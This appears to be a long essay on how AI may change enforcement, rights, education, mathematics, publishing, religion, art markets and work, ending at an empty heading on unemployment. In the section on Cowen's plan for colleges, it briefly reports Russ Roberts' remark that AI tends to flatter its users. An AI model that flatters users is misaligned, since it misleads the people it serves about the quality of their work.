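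Even an accurate model flags many innocent people when cheating is rare. If 20,000 of a million tax returns are seriously wrong, a model that catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 16,000 cheats and 49,000 honest people, so about three-quarters of the people it flags are innocent. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the IRS's inspector general found in 2025 that a high percentage of the audits its models selected ended with no change to the tax owed. When human auditors check the returns, these errors mostly waste time, but if software sent out the bills, each of the 49,000 honest people would have to prove their innocence.

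Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's "robodebt" scheme averaged people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year to check whether they had claimed too much in benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost his job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when he truthfully reported no income. The government wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before it ended the scheme.

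A reasonable limit would let software flag a case but require a named official, who has enough time and authority to say no, to decide it. The state should also have to prove the debt. This would slow enforcement, and staff cuts would make it harder still. FedScoop reports that an IRS official warned the agency could shelve a model for choosing audits because it may lack the staff to do them. Fewer audits would also leave less data to train the next model.

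If officials approve nearly everything the software recommends after a few seconds on each case, and half of the people who appeal win, the rule has failed because nobody is really reviewing the decisions. The rule matters more for police and soldiers, because it preserves their ability to refuse orders, and such refusals stopped the coup in 1991. It will also be harder to keep there, because a government that believes its rivals have automated their forces will want to do the same.

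### Rights that do not depend on usefulness

People who contribute nothing to the economy already have many rights. A prisoner can challenge his treatment in court, and a man in a coma still owns his house. It is unclear whether such rights would survive if most people contributed nothing.

In his conversation with Cowen, Acemoglu describes a liberalism that secures some individual freedom first and leaves communities to reach their own agreements about the rest. He also defends non-domination, the idea that people need protection from anyone with much greater power over them, which no individual can arrange alone. He admits that he has no perfect rule for cases where these values conflict. His account suggests that a citizen has a claim to a vote or a fair hearing because others could dominate her, and that losing her job strengthens that claim.

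A legislature could write such rights into law while workers still have bargaining power. It might guarantee everyone a vote, a minimum income that rises with national output, and a hearing before a human judge. Writing these rights into a constitution may not be enough, since Kuwait's emir suspended a parliament that the constitution had established. Rights last longer when several bodies can defend them, so courts and local governments would need their own budgets, and humans would have to keep command of the police. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that argue on each person's behalf, which could help someone who can't afford a lawyer. A delegate would be of little use in a dispute with a ministry if the company that supplied it also advised that ministry.

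Making rights very hard to change is also risky, because the people who write them in 2027 might misunderstand what their grandchildren will need. A short list of rights is therefore safer than the 250 pages that Cowen fears.

People with the least bargaining power, such as migrants, prisoners and those who have never had a job, would probably lose their rights first, so their treatment is worth watching closely. Warning signs would include a minimum income that officials make conditional on good behaviour, or an emergency suspension of elections that the government keeps renewing. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. These safeguards are not such a plan either, but voters can still demand them.

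## Schools, universities and research

A government that needs skilled taxpayers has a practical reason to pay for schools and universities. If AI weakens that reason, these institutions will have to justify their cost by their other benefits. Universities teach, certify ability for employers, train researchers, produce knowledge and try to shape their students' character. They sell most of this as one package, so a student who wants only the certificate also pays for the seminars and, indirectly, for some of her professors' research. Cheap AI affects each of these jobs differently, so they could end up being offered separately.

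### Teaching and the school bans

Good explanations used to be scarce, because a teacher with thirty pupils has little time for each of them. Russ Roberts, host of the podcast EconTalk and president of Shalem College in Jerusalem, says in an interview with Cowen that AI never gets tired or bored however often a student asks for a clearer example (EconTalk 2026). But better explanations alone may not improve schools, because students also learn by doing the work themselves, and AI can do it for them.

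There is little good evidence so far on how AI affects learning. Stanford researchers reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in schools and found only 52 that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). A study that just compares students who use AI with those who don't cannot tell whether AI helped or whether keener students took it up first. In the 52 better studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Some of these studies probably tested models much weaker than today's, so they may understate both how well AI can teach and how tempting it is to let AI do the work.

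In September 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI without waiting for better evidence. New York City banned it for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York's ban is easier to defend, since young children learn to read, write and calculate by practising. Los Angeles also covers 17-year-olds, who will soon compete for jobs with people who have used AI for years. A ban on all student use also rules out the AI explanations and practice that seem to help, and schools can hardly enforce it at home, where getting AI to write an essay is easiest. Both districts could easily reverse their decisions, and they would learn more if they lifted the ban first in a random half of their schools.

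### Cowen's plan for colleges

Cowen would do nearly the opposite in universities. He told Roberts that colleges should devote about a third of course time to using AI, since almost every job will require it. He thinks this would displace little else, because students can learn to question an AI about Homer's *Odyssey* while studying the poem. Knowing what to ask is difficult, and a beginner might not think to ask whether poets composed the work orally, or what people used for money. Cowen admits that few professors could teach such a course, and suggests that students might teach the professors.

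Cowen requires students in his class on the history of economic thought to write with AI, expects better papers and grades the joint product. He would also teach them to write unaided, because he regards writing as a way of learning to think. To discourage cheating, he would have students write 2 or 3 per cent of their work in a locked room without AI, which is one or two essays for a student who writes fifty, and call them in if that work was much worse than the rest. He recognises that a poor supervised essay is weak evidence of cheating by students who panic in exams, so he would ask for more supervised essays before accusing anybody. The threat of being called in might still deter a lot of cheating.

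He also wants colleges to let each student take one course run by AI. The University of Austin, a small college in Texas, told him it offered 30 classes a semester, none of them on Tudor England. When he asked an audience there who would like one, seven or eight students raised their hands. The AI would draw up the reading list, set the quizzes and grade the papers. A human coach would help with the structure, without needing to know any Tudor history, and could check the final grade. Students would stop taking AI courses if they missed human teaching. Adam Smith similarly wanted professors to compete for students.

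Popularity is a poor test of teaching, though, because students may choose a course because it is easy or flatters them. Roberts said that AI tends to flatter users, and Cowen replied that users can easily change that. A college could compare the AI course with the ordinary one by giving both groups of students the same supervised exam. Cowen has tried only an informal comparison. He told his students to learn a model by the economist David Ricardo from AI, then taught it himself, and asked them to compare the two without telling him their conclusions.

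### Certificates and character

Employers use degrees to judge ability, just as employers on Freelancer.com used written proposals until AI could write them. Degrees earned through unsupervised coursework have the same problem, because AI could do the coursework. Cowen expects AI to certify people better than universities do, by spending a day testing each person's knowledge, strengths, weaknesses and temperament. He thinks universities could do this now but don't want to break up the package they sell.

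His own experience suggests it will be harder than that. Applicants to Emerging Ventures, the grant programme he runs, ask AI what he is likely to ask them, so he constantly needs new questions. An AI examiner used by millions would attract far more coaching. The economist Walter Williams got round this in his graduate class by handing out about a hundred hard questions on the first day and drawing the final exam from them, so students could prepare only by learning to think like economists. That still works if they sit the exam without AI. Employers would also need evidence that an AI assessment of someone's temperament predicts how she will behave at work, and a single day of assessment can't show whether she will persist with something difficult for four years.

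Character formation is probably the part of education that depends least on AI. Roberts says students come to Shalem to become something, and most of their first-year classes are groups of 25 or fewer who struggle with the same books. Some of the students reading the *Iliad* have recently come back from a war. Cowen replied that an AI course could require groups too. That is true, but the benefit would then come from the other students. When Roberts asked a former senior Israeli officer how to select applicants for leadership, the officer recommended taking them into the woods for three days. Few colleges would do that, but many could afford more seminars if AI took over the lectures.

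### Fewer intellectuals

Cowen told his audience in London that AI already knows more than people like him, so starting a career as an intellectual will pay less. Established thinkers can live on their reputations. He expects fewer successors, though they may matter more, as the few famous philosophers of the nineteenth century did. Falling birth rates and enrolments will also shrink universities. Companies, religious bodies, rich patrons and spouses would support many of the remaining intellectuals, and Stripe already pays several people to write. He expects philosophy to become less specialised and closer to ordinary life, with more writers like Susan Sontag, whom a leading philosophy department might not have hired.

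Cowen's historical examples support only part of this. He mentions Hegel, Kierkegaard and Derek Parfit, who he believes had no doctorate in philosophy. Kierkegaard did live largely on an inheritance, but Hegel was a professor in Berlin, and Parfit spent most of his career as a fellow of an Oxford college. They show that philosophers can do without a doctorate, but two of the three still relied on a university for their living. A writer on a company's payroll is also badly placed to criticise it, whereas a tenured professor can do so safely. Cowen concedes that he may want more people like himself for selfish reasons, and that he can never judge this objectively.

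### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematicians have already seen what happens when a machine can do the work that made their reputations. In the autumn of 2026, AI settled a series of questions that experts had worked on for decades:

- Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two standard assumptions about how long computers need for certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it.
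- OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly beating the standard approximate solutions to many optimisation problems is extremely hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that a specialist who had worked on it for years called the construction completely new.
- OpenAI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts confirmed this in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).
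- Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the result and its extension to a wider family of functions.
- OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid, as Huiberts (2026) explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*
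- Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, with a five-page paper that constructs a counterexample. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described it in December.

### The medallists' objection

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, had objected before any of these proofs appeared. One of them published their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). It came out on 11 September, a week after AI had solved another of the field's biggest problems, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accepted that AI could solve major problems, but they objected that companies were using such problems as a benchmark and that this harmed mathematics.

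The medallists describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem almost always took a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put in a textbook. If AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them, the list of known truths will grow without anybody understanding much more. The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

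The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that people have repeatedly changed their idea of what counts as understanding, first with symbols, then with numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The human proof that classified the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen's employer competes in this field, but the example is fair. In the same blog's *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford admits that he fears for his job too, but argues that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand mathematics and should not keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

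The autumn's results give some support to both sides. Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved on the machine's proof, so people do take up AI's ideas when they have the expertise and the time. Some AI proofs are also short enough to read in an afternoon. But the Riemann proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A 76,000-line version followed within a week, but that is still far too long for most people to read. If one mathematician needed a month to digest each of the seven hundred or more papers that OpenAI released on 6 October, the whole batch would take at least 58 years. The medallists seem right that too few people are available to do this, though a slower release would mostly solve the problem. Whether mathematicians would still find proving theorems worthwhile is a separate question.

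### Who counts as the author

The medallists' complaint about credit became a wider quarrel over authorship. In June 2026 mathematicians had published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Harris (2026), who helped draft it, worried in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that companies' publicity was distorting what mathematics is for. The declaration reserves authorship for humans, as Quanta Magazine reports in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). OpenAI lists the company as the author of its papers, while Anthropic lists Claude.

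An author gets credit for a paper and has to answer for its mistakes. Claude cannot answer for mistakes, though a company can at least correct a paper. The Yang–Mills proof shows why somebody must. The expert committee accepted the mathematics but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. A proof checker would not catch this problem, because it verifies the steps of an argument and not its citations.

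Khanna, Putterman and Song handled this better in November, when they posted a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. They took responsibility for the paper by putting their names on it, and they avoided claiming ideas they didn't have by disclosing AI's role. Journals could require both.

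By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some help from AI, according to Quanta. That figure covers both using AI to find references and using it to find the proof. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, therefore wants authors to state what the AI did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, urges journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure compulsory, and begins by listing his own uses of AI, including finding words he had forgotten. Honest disclosure is hard to enforce. In September, De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked a week's new papers in two fields for such statements and contacted authors about their responsibility to report their methods, which few editors could do for every paper.

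### What mathematicians rebuilt and what they patched

Of all their practices, mathematicians came closest to rebuilding proof checking in 2026. Referees can take months over a long paper and still miss errors. The people who maintain Lean, a program that checks proofs, certified the Riemann proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. A reader no longer needs to rely on the author's reputation or the referee's patience. But Lean can't judge whether a theorem is interesting, and biologists have no equivalent program for checking experiments.

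People still decide which papers deserve attention, and the changes to that process have all been stopgaps. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post most of their new papers on arXiv, a free website where volunteer moderators screen submissions before any journal reviews them. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Cowen had told Roberts in February that any open submission process would become overloaded.

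Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, lists arXiv's stopgap measures. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began requiring newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author; previously, a university email address had been enough. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submitted unchecked AI errors. Experts in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on such a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

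On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active at a time, a cap it called a stopgap. The chair of its editorial advisory council said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

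Several things could explain the rise. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, predicted that large teams would take turns submitting. It also doesn't limit people who submit only one or two papers a month. If 500 people had each sent ten papers in September, the cap would have removed 4,000, but slightly more papers from everyone else would hide the effect. Submissions had also grown by nearly 3 per cent a month over the previous two years, and at that rate October would have reached about 41,500 without a cap. One month cannot settle much, and the total may be the wrong measure. The cap was meant to share moderators' time fairly, so shorter delays and fewer support tickets would be better signs that it worked.

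Avasthi (2026), who writes about open science, objects that arXiv has tied how much science people can publish to how much time its volunteers can spare. A researcher with AI agents running analyses overnight may have more than two good results in a month, and papers that moderators reject also count towards the limit. She is right that the limit treats a careful author and a spammer alike, but someone has to read the papers, and no one has yet built a filter that does this reliably. The endorsement rule is harder on newcomers, because it favours people whom established authors already know, much as hiring on Freelancer.com came to favour people with past work.

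### Training the next researchers

AI also creates a problem for the training of new mathematicians. The medallists explain that supervisors often choose a student's problems mainly to develop her skills. A good first problem is within her reach and new enough to publish, and AI can now solve many such problems. She would still learn from solving one herself, but the published result would be weak evidence of her ability.

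Universities could separate the work students do to learn from the work that shows what they have learned. Work done to learn doesn't have to be original, since undergraduates already learn by proving theorems that others proved centuries ago. To assess students, universities could rely more on the oral examination that ends many doctorates, in which examiners question the candidate about her thesis. For a thesis, a student could also find the main idea in a long AI proof and explain it in twenty pages. That would be useful, but so far mostly experts have done it, and beginners may first need years of solving problems unaided.

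Guo proposes a stricter rule for judging papers that would give people no credit for anything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if they did it by hand. The rule rewards choosing good problems and inventing concepts. But AI can reproduce more with every new model, so a student could spend three years on a thesis that lost most of its credit a month before she finished. The rule would work better for evaluating senior researchers than students.

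Money may be a greater obstacle. Many American doctoral students support themselves by teaching undergraduates, and a university that moved its introductory courses to AI would need fewer of them. Mathematics could then lose the people who might one day understand the machines' proofs. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), one mathematician said that without adaptation there would be no more mathematics in 50 years. That may be too gloomy, but a department that admits no students for a decade can't easily start again, because experienced supervisors retire. Keeping a thousand doctoral places open at $60,000 each would cost $60 million a year, a modest price for preserving the ability to train mathematicians.

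## Religion, art and things made by people

Governments can pay universities to keep training mathematicians even if machines prove most of the theorems, but churches and artists rely mainly on believers and buyers, who are free to go elsewhere. Cowen expects AI to take some authority from the clergy, although he also thinks people will value songs and ideas more when they come from a human being. His forecast therefore assumes that people will care more about whether a human wrote a song than about whether a human explains the Bible.

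### Home-made scriptures

Cowen thinks AI will make it easy for anyone to write sacred books, and he guesses about 2 per cent of people will do it. Some would found new religions, but he expects most to add to an old one, for example with their own supplement to the Book of Mormon. He also expects believers to take their questions to AI, since he is pretty sure no priest knows the Bible as well as the strongest models. A pastor whom nobody consults would find it harder to forbid such additions. Cowen thinks priests, rabbis and imams will become "maybe modestly less important", and he isn't convinced the result will be good.

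He offers no survey to support the 2 per cent, which would mean more than five million authors of scripture among American adults alone. Most of them would probably write for themselves, so their books would be more like diaries than the founding texts of religions. AI can write a book as long as the Book of Mormon very quickly, but it can't supply a congregation, and writing the text has seldom been the hard part of founding a religion. Joseph Smith published that book in 1830, and it lasted because thousands of people joined his church, moved west with it and brought up their children in it.

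Explaining texts is also only part of what the clergy do, and its importance varies between religions. The Catholic Church teaches that only a priest can absolve sins, so a chatbot would not replace him in the confessional, however well it explained scripture. A religious scholar whose standing rests mostly on learning has more to lose from AI. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas lists the clergy among the workers who should keep their place, because people value the human being as well as the service.

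AI might also move authority upwards. A parishioner can now check a sermon against official doctrine in seconds, so the Vatican could gain some of the influence that local priests lose. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching) in which he warned of a "culture of power" fuelled by AI and the digital revolution (Brockhaus, 2026, *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*). *A.I. and the human person* (Massaro, 2026) describes Leo's judgments as measured and notes that they cover the technology's promises as well as its risks. Independent Protestant congregations have no leader who can set out a shared position, as the pope can for more than a billion Catholics, so Cowen's home-made additions would probably spread more easily among them.

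New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on AI* (2025) quotes an earlier talk at DeepMind in which Cowen predicted that AIs would become oracles that blend religions. A person might be part Christian and part Buddhist, and nominal monotheism would turn into "a kind of semi-polytheism". This is hard to reconcile with his newer prediction that people will have their own scriptures. If hundreds of millions of believers consult the same few models, their beliefs may grow more alike, and the companies that decide how those models answer could influence more believers than any bishop. The newer prediction would look stronger if congregations began to read their members' AI-written texts in worship.

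### What a label is worth

Researchers usually test whether people value human origin by showing them the same work under different labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 such experiments on ChatGPT's creative writing, with 27,491 participants. Readers who believed that AI had written a piece, or helped with it, rated it 6.2 per cent lower on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Neither humanising the AI nor presenting the work as a collaboration reliably shrank the gap.

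AI models favour text labelled as human-written even more strongly than people do. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 models to compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions, sometimes with the labels swapped. The bias towards whichever text carried the human label was 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the models. If AI agents one day choose books and music for their owners, human labels could become more valuable, whether or not they are true.

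In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by people, but they did not have to pay anything. Readers who rate a story don't have to give anything up either. To avoid this weakness, Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 Americans to give up money or time. All of them read the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the others knew that it came from ChatGPT. Abel and Johnson then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it.

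Readers who knew about ChatGPT's role rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, which puts the average reader in that group below about 61 per cent of the other group. Both groups offered about 18 cents and nearly the same amount of work to read the rest. Even the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more did not pay more for it. People halfway through a story may want to know how it ends, and they decided in private, so nobody would admire them for supporting human authors. People may choose differently when buying a painting for the living room, where visitors will see it.

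The best evidence of a price difference between human and AI work comes from an experiment on rarity. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, telling some that only one copy existed and others that there were many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 per cent and that of AI-made prints by 21 per cent, apparently because bidders felt that an AI could always make another. Imas does not say how many people took part. Heinrich (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a further test for June and July 2026, with auctions of artworks and poem-printed mugs labelled as either human or AI work.

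Some people do buy AI art. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) describes Christie's first auction devoted to it, held in early 2025 despite protests from artists over the use of their work as training data. The sale brought in over $700,000. Many of the works came from well-known artists who used AI, so buyers could still own a rare object by a famous artist.

### Whether the premium will last

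Raj, Berg and Seamans finished their experiments in June 2024, when most readers had seen little AI fiction, and they say it is unclear whether the penalty will last as people read more of it. Abel and Johnson found no significant difference in the label's effect between readers who followed AI closely and those who did not. This is some evidence that the penalty will not shrink with familiarity, but following AI news is a poor proxy for years of reading AI novels.

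Quality won't protect the premium on human-made work. *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (Il Foglio, 2026) reports a study in which 1,682 readers rated AI stories 6 per cent higher than human ones and 8 per cent more engaging. *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (University of Michigan, 2026) reports that even experts often preferred passages written by AI trained on an author's books. Human work then has to sell on its origin, so buyers need to know whether a person made it.

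People are bad at telling AI pictures from human ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 unlabelled pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and judged which were made by a person. The median score was 60 per cent, against 50 expected by chance. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 77 per cent of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 55 per cent of the time. Among those who most disliked AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and four-fifths of these thought a human had made it.

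The participants were readers of one blog, so the exact figures may not apply to the public. Chen and colleagues also cannot tell whether people like a picture more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they like it. The second explanation would be awkward for human artists, because the more people liked a machine's picture, the more likely they would be to credit it to a person.

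Doubt about labels also hurts honest sellers. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a drawing by a person and $40 for the same drawing by a machine. If machines made half of the drawings sold as handmade and nobody can tell which, a sensible buyer offers $70. An artist who needs $80 to cover her time stops selling, the share of fakes rises, and the next buyer offers less. The economist George Akerlof described this spiral in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

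### AI music and proof of origin

Fakes are arriving fastest in music. Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 75,000 a day, or 44 per cent of new uploads, by April 2026, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026). In a survey that Deezer (2025) commissioned, 97 per cent of 9,000 people in eight countries could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music.

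AI-generated tracks make up 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and the company judges about 85 per cent of those streams to be fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. Genuine listening to them would then be less than half a per cent of all streams. Many uploaders seem to want fake plays more than fans, so the low share isn't evidence that the public dislikes AI music.

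WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that streaming services pay royalties out of a limited pool. If 3 per cent of the plays behind a $1 million pool come from bots and nobody notices, musicians lose $30,000. In 2026 a North Carolina musician pleaded guilty to a streaming fraud involving hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, according to the law firm Venable (2026). Deezer does not pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, and it tags AI music so that listeners can see what they are playing. In April, SoundGuys described it as the only service that did this and published its figures. Another service removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year, which protects the pool but does not tell listeners which of the remaining tracks are AI-generated.

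Detection software also makes mistakes. Deezer receives roughly 95,000 tracks a day besides the AI-generated ones, so a tool that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would mislabel 950 tracks every day. Certification is an alternative. Inspectors could examine drafts and recordings, much as French authorities check that champagne comes from Champagne, but a forger could use AI to make the drafts too. A musicians' union could vouch for its members, though it would have a reason to admit newcomers slowly.

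Someone would also have to define human work, because a songwriter might use AI to clean up a recording or find a rhyme. Readers rated writing lower even when AI had only helped with it, so requiring full disclosure would penalize honest artists for minor help and reward those who kept quiet.

### What stays scarce

Imas thinks the desire for human involvement could keep many people in work. He points to farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on other things. He cites research that attributes over 75 per cent of such shifts between industries to rising incomes. He expects the same when AI makes goods and office work cheap, and thinks much of the money will go to the "relational sector", where a person's involvement is part of what the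 customer buys.

He gives two reasons for expecting this demand to keep growing. First, richer households already spend a larger share of their budgets on it. The top fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Second, people want what others can't have, and that wish is hard to satisfy. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product once they learned that others, picked at random, couldn't get it. Imas also points to Starbucks, which cut staff and automated, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

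Imas does not claim that labour's share of income will not fall. He also thinks the argument works less well for poor countries that rely on selling standard goods to rich ones. Within rich countries, the argument depends on who gets the gains, since people who have lost their wages cannot buy handmade goods. Employing ten million more Americans at $60,000 each would take $600 billion of extra spending a year, or about $4,500 per household.

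Trammell doubts that the premium can support many jobs. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), he argues that new machine-made goods will compete with human services for people's time as well as their money. Most people would rather stay at home than sit through a mediocre film, even a free one. Live performances by people will likewise face better and better alternatives. Spending on the arts, entertainment and recreation is 1.1 per cent of American output today, and pay in that sector is less than 0.6 per cent of output. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell added that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers.

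The premium for human singers could be large and lasting but still go to a handful of people, because one star's recordings can satisfy everyone. Trammell allows that a few top entertainers might keep labour's share of income from reaching zero while everyone else's share shrank. Nurses and teachers do not face this problem, because each can look after only so many people at a time.

Imas puts these caring and teaching jobs at the centre of his case. Together with hospitality and similar services, they employ nearly 50 million Americans. But customers mostly pay for the work itself, which until now only people could do. An experiment on art prints can't show how much extra they would pay just to have a person do it. A patient may want a doctor to explain her diagnosis but prefer a machine to help her to the toilet. Trammell notes that many passengers already prefer a driverless taxi. The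 premium for a person seems safest where a relationship develops over time, as between a child and a teacher, and weakest in brief, routine dealings such as processing an insurance claim.

### Charisma and presence

Audiences at a live concert don't need a certificate to know that people are making the music. Cowen expects face-to-face contact to gain value because knowing things will no longer set anyone apart. Since GPT-4 came out in 2023, he has written less and made two and a half times as many appearances in person as before, and he insisted on giving his London talk in the room instead of by video. He expects people to put more effort into looking distinctive and leaving an impression. He says this doesn't require beauty, since Napoleon had charisma even though he seems to have been short and ugly. He thinks about 85 per cent of people would welcome a life with less reading and more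 company.

Cowen says his own strategy is going very well, but he was already famous for his books and his blog. An unknown economist who gave up writing to make speeches might draw few people. Cowen also expects fewer creators, each of them more important. That seems to conflict with a taste for live contact, because he can't speak in London and Houston on the same evening, and one of those audiences has to book somebody else. Live work will spread income widely if people mainly want a person in the room, as they do with a wedding band, and concentrate it if they want a particular star such as Taylor Swift.

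A greater reward for presence would also be unfair to some people. Many orchestras audition candidates behind a screen so that the judges hear only the playing. Written exams and printed books also let people be judged without being seen or heard, which has helped shy people, disabled people and people whose accents count against them. Cowen is not worried about superficiality, because modern people have far more choice of clothes and haircuts than their medieval ancestors and are not miserable about it. But being memorable is partly a positional good, valuable because others have less of it, so much of the extra effort would cancel out.

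## What people lose when they stop working

Most people get whatever standing they have from an ordinary job, and a government that replaced their wages would not necessarily replace that standing. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent American poll in which 67 per cent of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The poll isn't enough to establish whether they are right, but millions of people already live without jobs, and researchers have studied some of them for almost a century.

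### Marienthal and the latent benefits of work

Marienthal, a village near Vienna with 1,486 inhabitants, depended on a textile factory that closed at the start of the Depression. By 1932, 367 of its 478 households had no one with a job. According to Marcus's *Austria*, the socialist leader Otto Bauer suggested studying the village to find out whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary. A team from Vienna spent the winter of 1931–32 there, and the psychologist Marie Jahoda wrote most of the resulting book.

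In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found apathy among the unemployed, whose leisure they called a "tragic gift". Library loans fell by 49 per cent in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. The athletic club lost about half its members and the Social Democratic Party a third, although both had cut their fees to almost nothing for the unemployed. One man who filled in an hourly record of his day wrote of the late morning only that "in the meantime midday comes around". The researchers also counted how often people stopped as they walked along the main street. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of 32 women, who still had households to run.

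But the villagers had also lost most of their income. On the day before relief money arrived, 19 of 38 schoolchildren brought dry bread or nothing for lunch, and on the day after, only 2 did. The study therefore could not separate the effects of losing work from the effects of losing money. It also missed about sixty people, probably the more energetic ones, who had already emigrated.

Jahoda later argued that work mattered a great deal apart from its pay. She called pay the manifest benefit of a job, the one people take it for, and listed five latent benefits that come unplanned: a structure to the day, regular contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status, and a reason to be active. The psychologist David Fryer objected that poverty caused most of the harm of unemployment, because people without money cannot plan or act freely.

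Both money and the latent benefits of work, such as status and daily structure, seem to matter for mental health. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) pooled 106 studies, mostly from Western countries, and found that unemployed people reported less of all five latent benefits than people with jobs. The gap was widest for status, where the average unemployed person scored below about 83 per cent of the employed. When money and the latent benefits were used together to predict mental health, money was a slightly stronger predictor than shared purpose, daily structure and status, while social contact and activity added little. *The Benefits of Work* (Aitken, Cannon and colleagues, 2023), which combined data on 69,723 people, also concluded that both money and latent benefits matter.

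The latent benefits do not seem to require an interesting job. In a representative German sample, even unskilled manual workers reported more of them than people without work, according to *The need for work*. But together with pay, these benefits explained only 19 per cent of the variation in mental health in the studies that Paul and colleagues pooled, so mental health depends on much more than having a job.

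### What unemployment does

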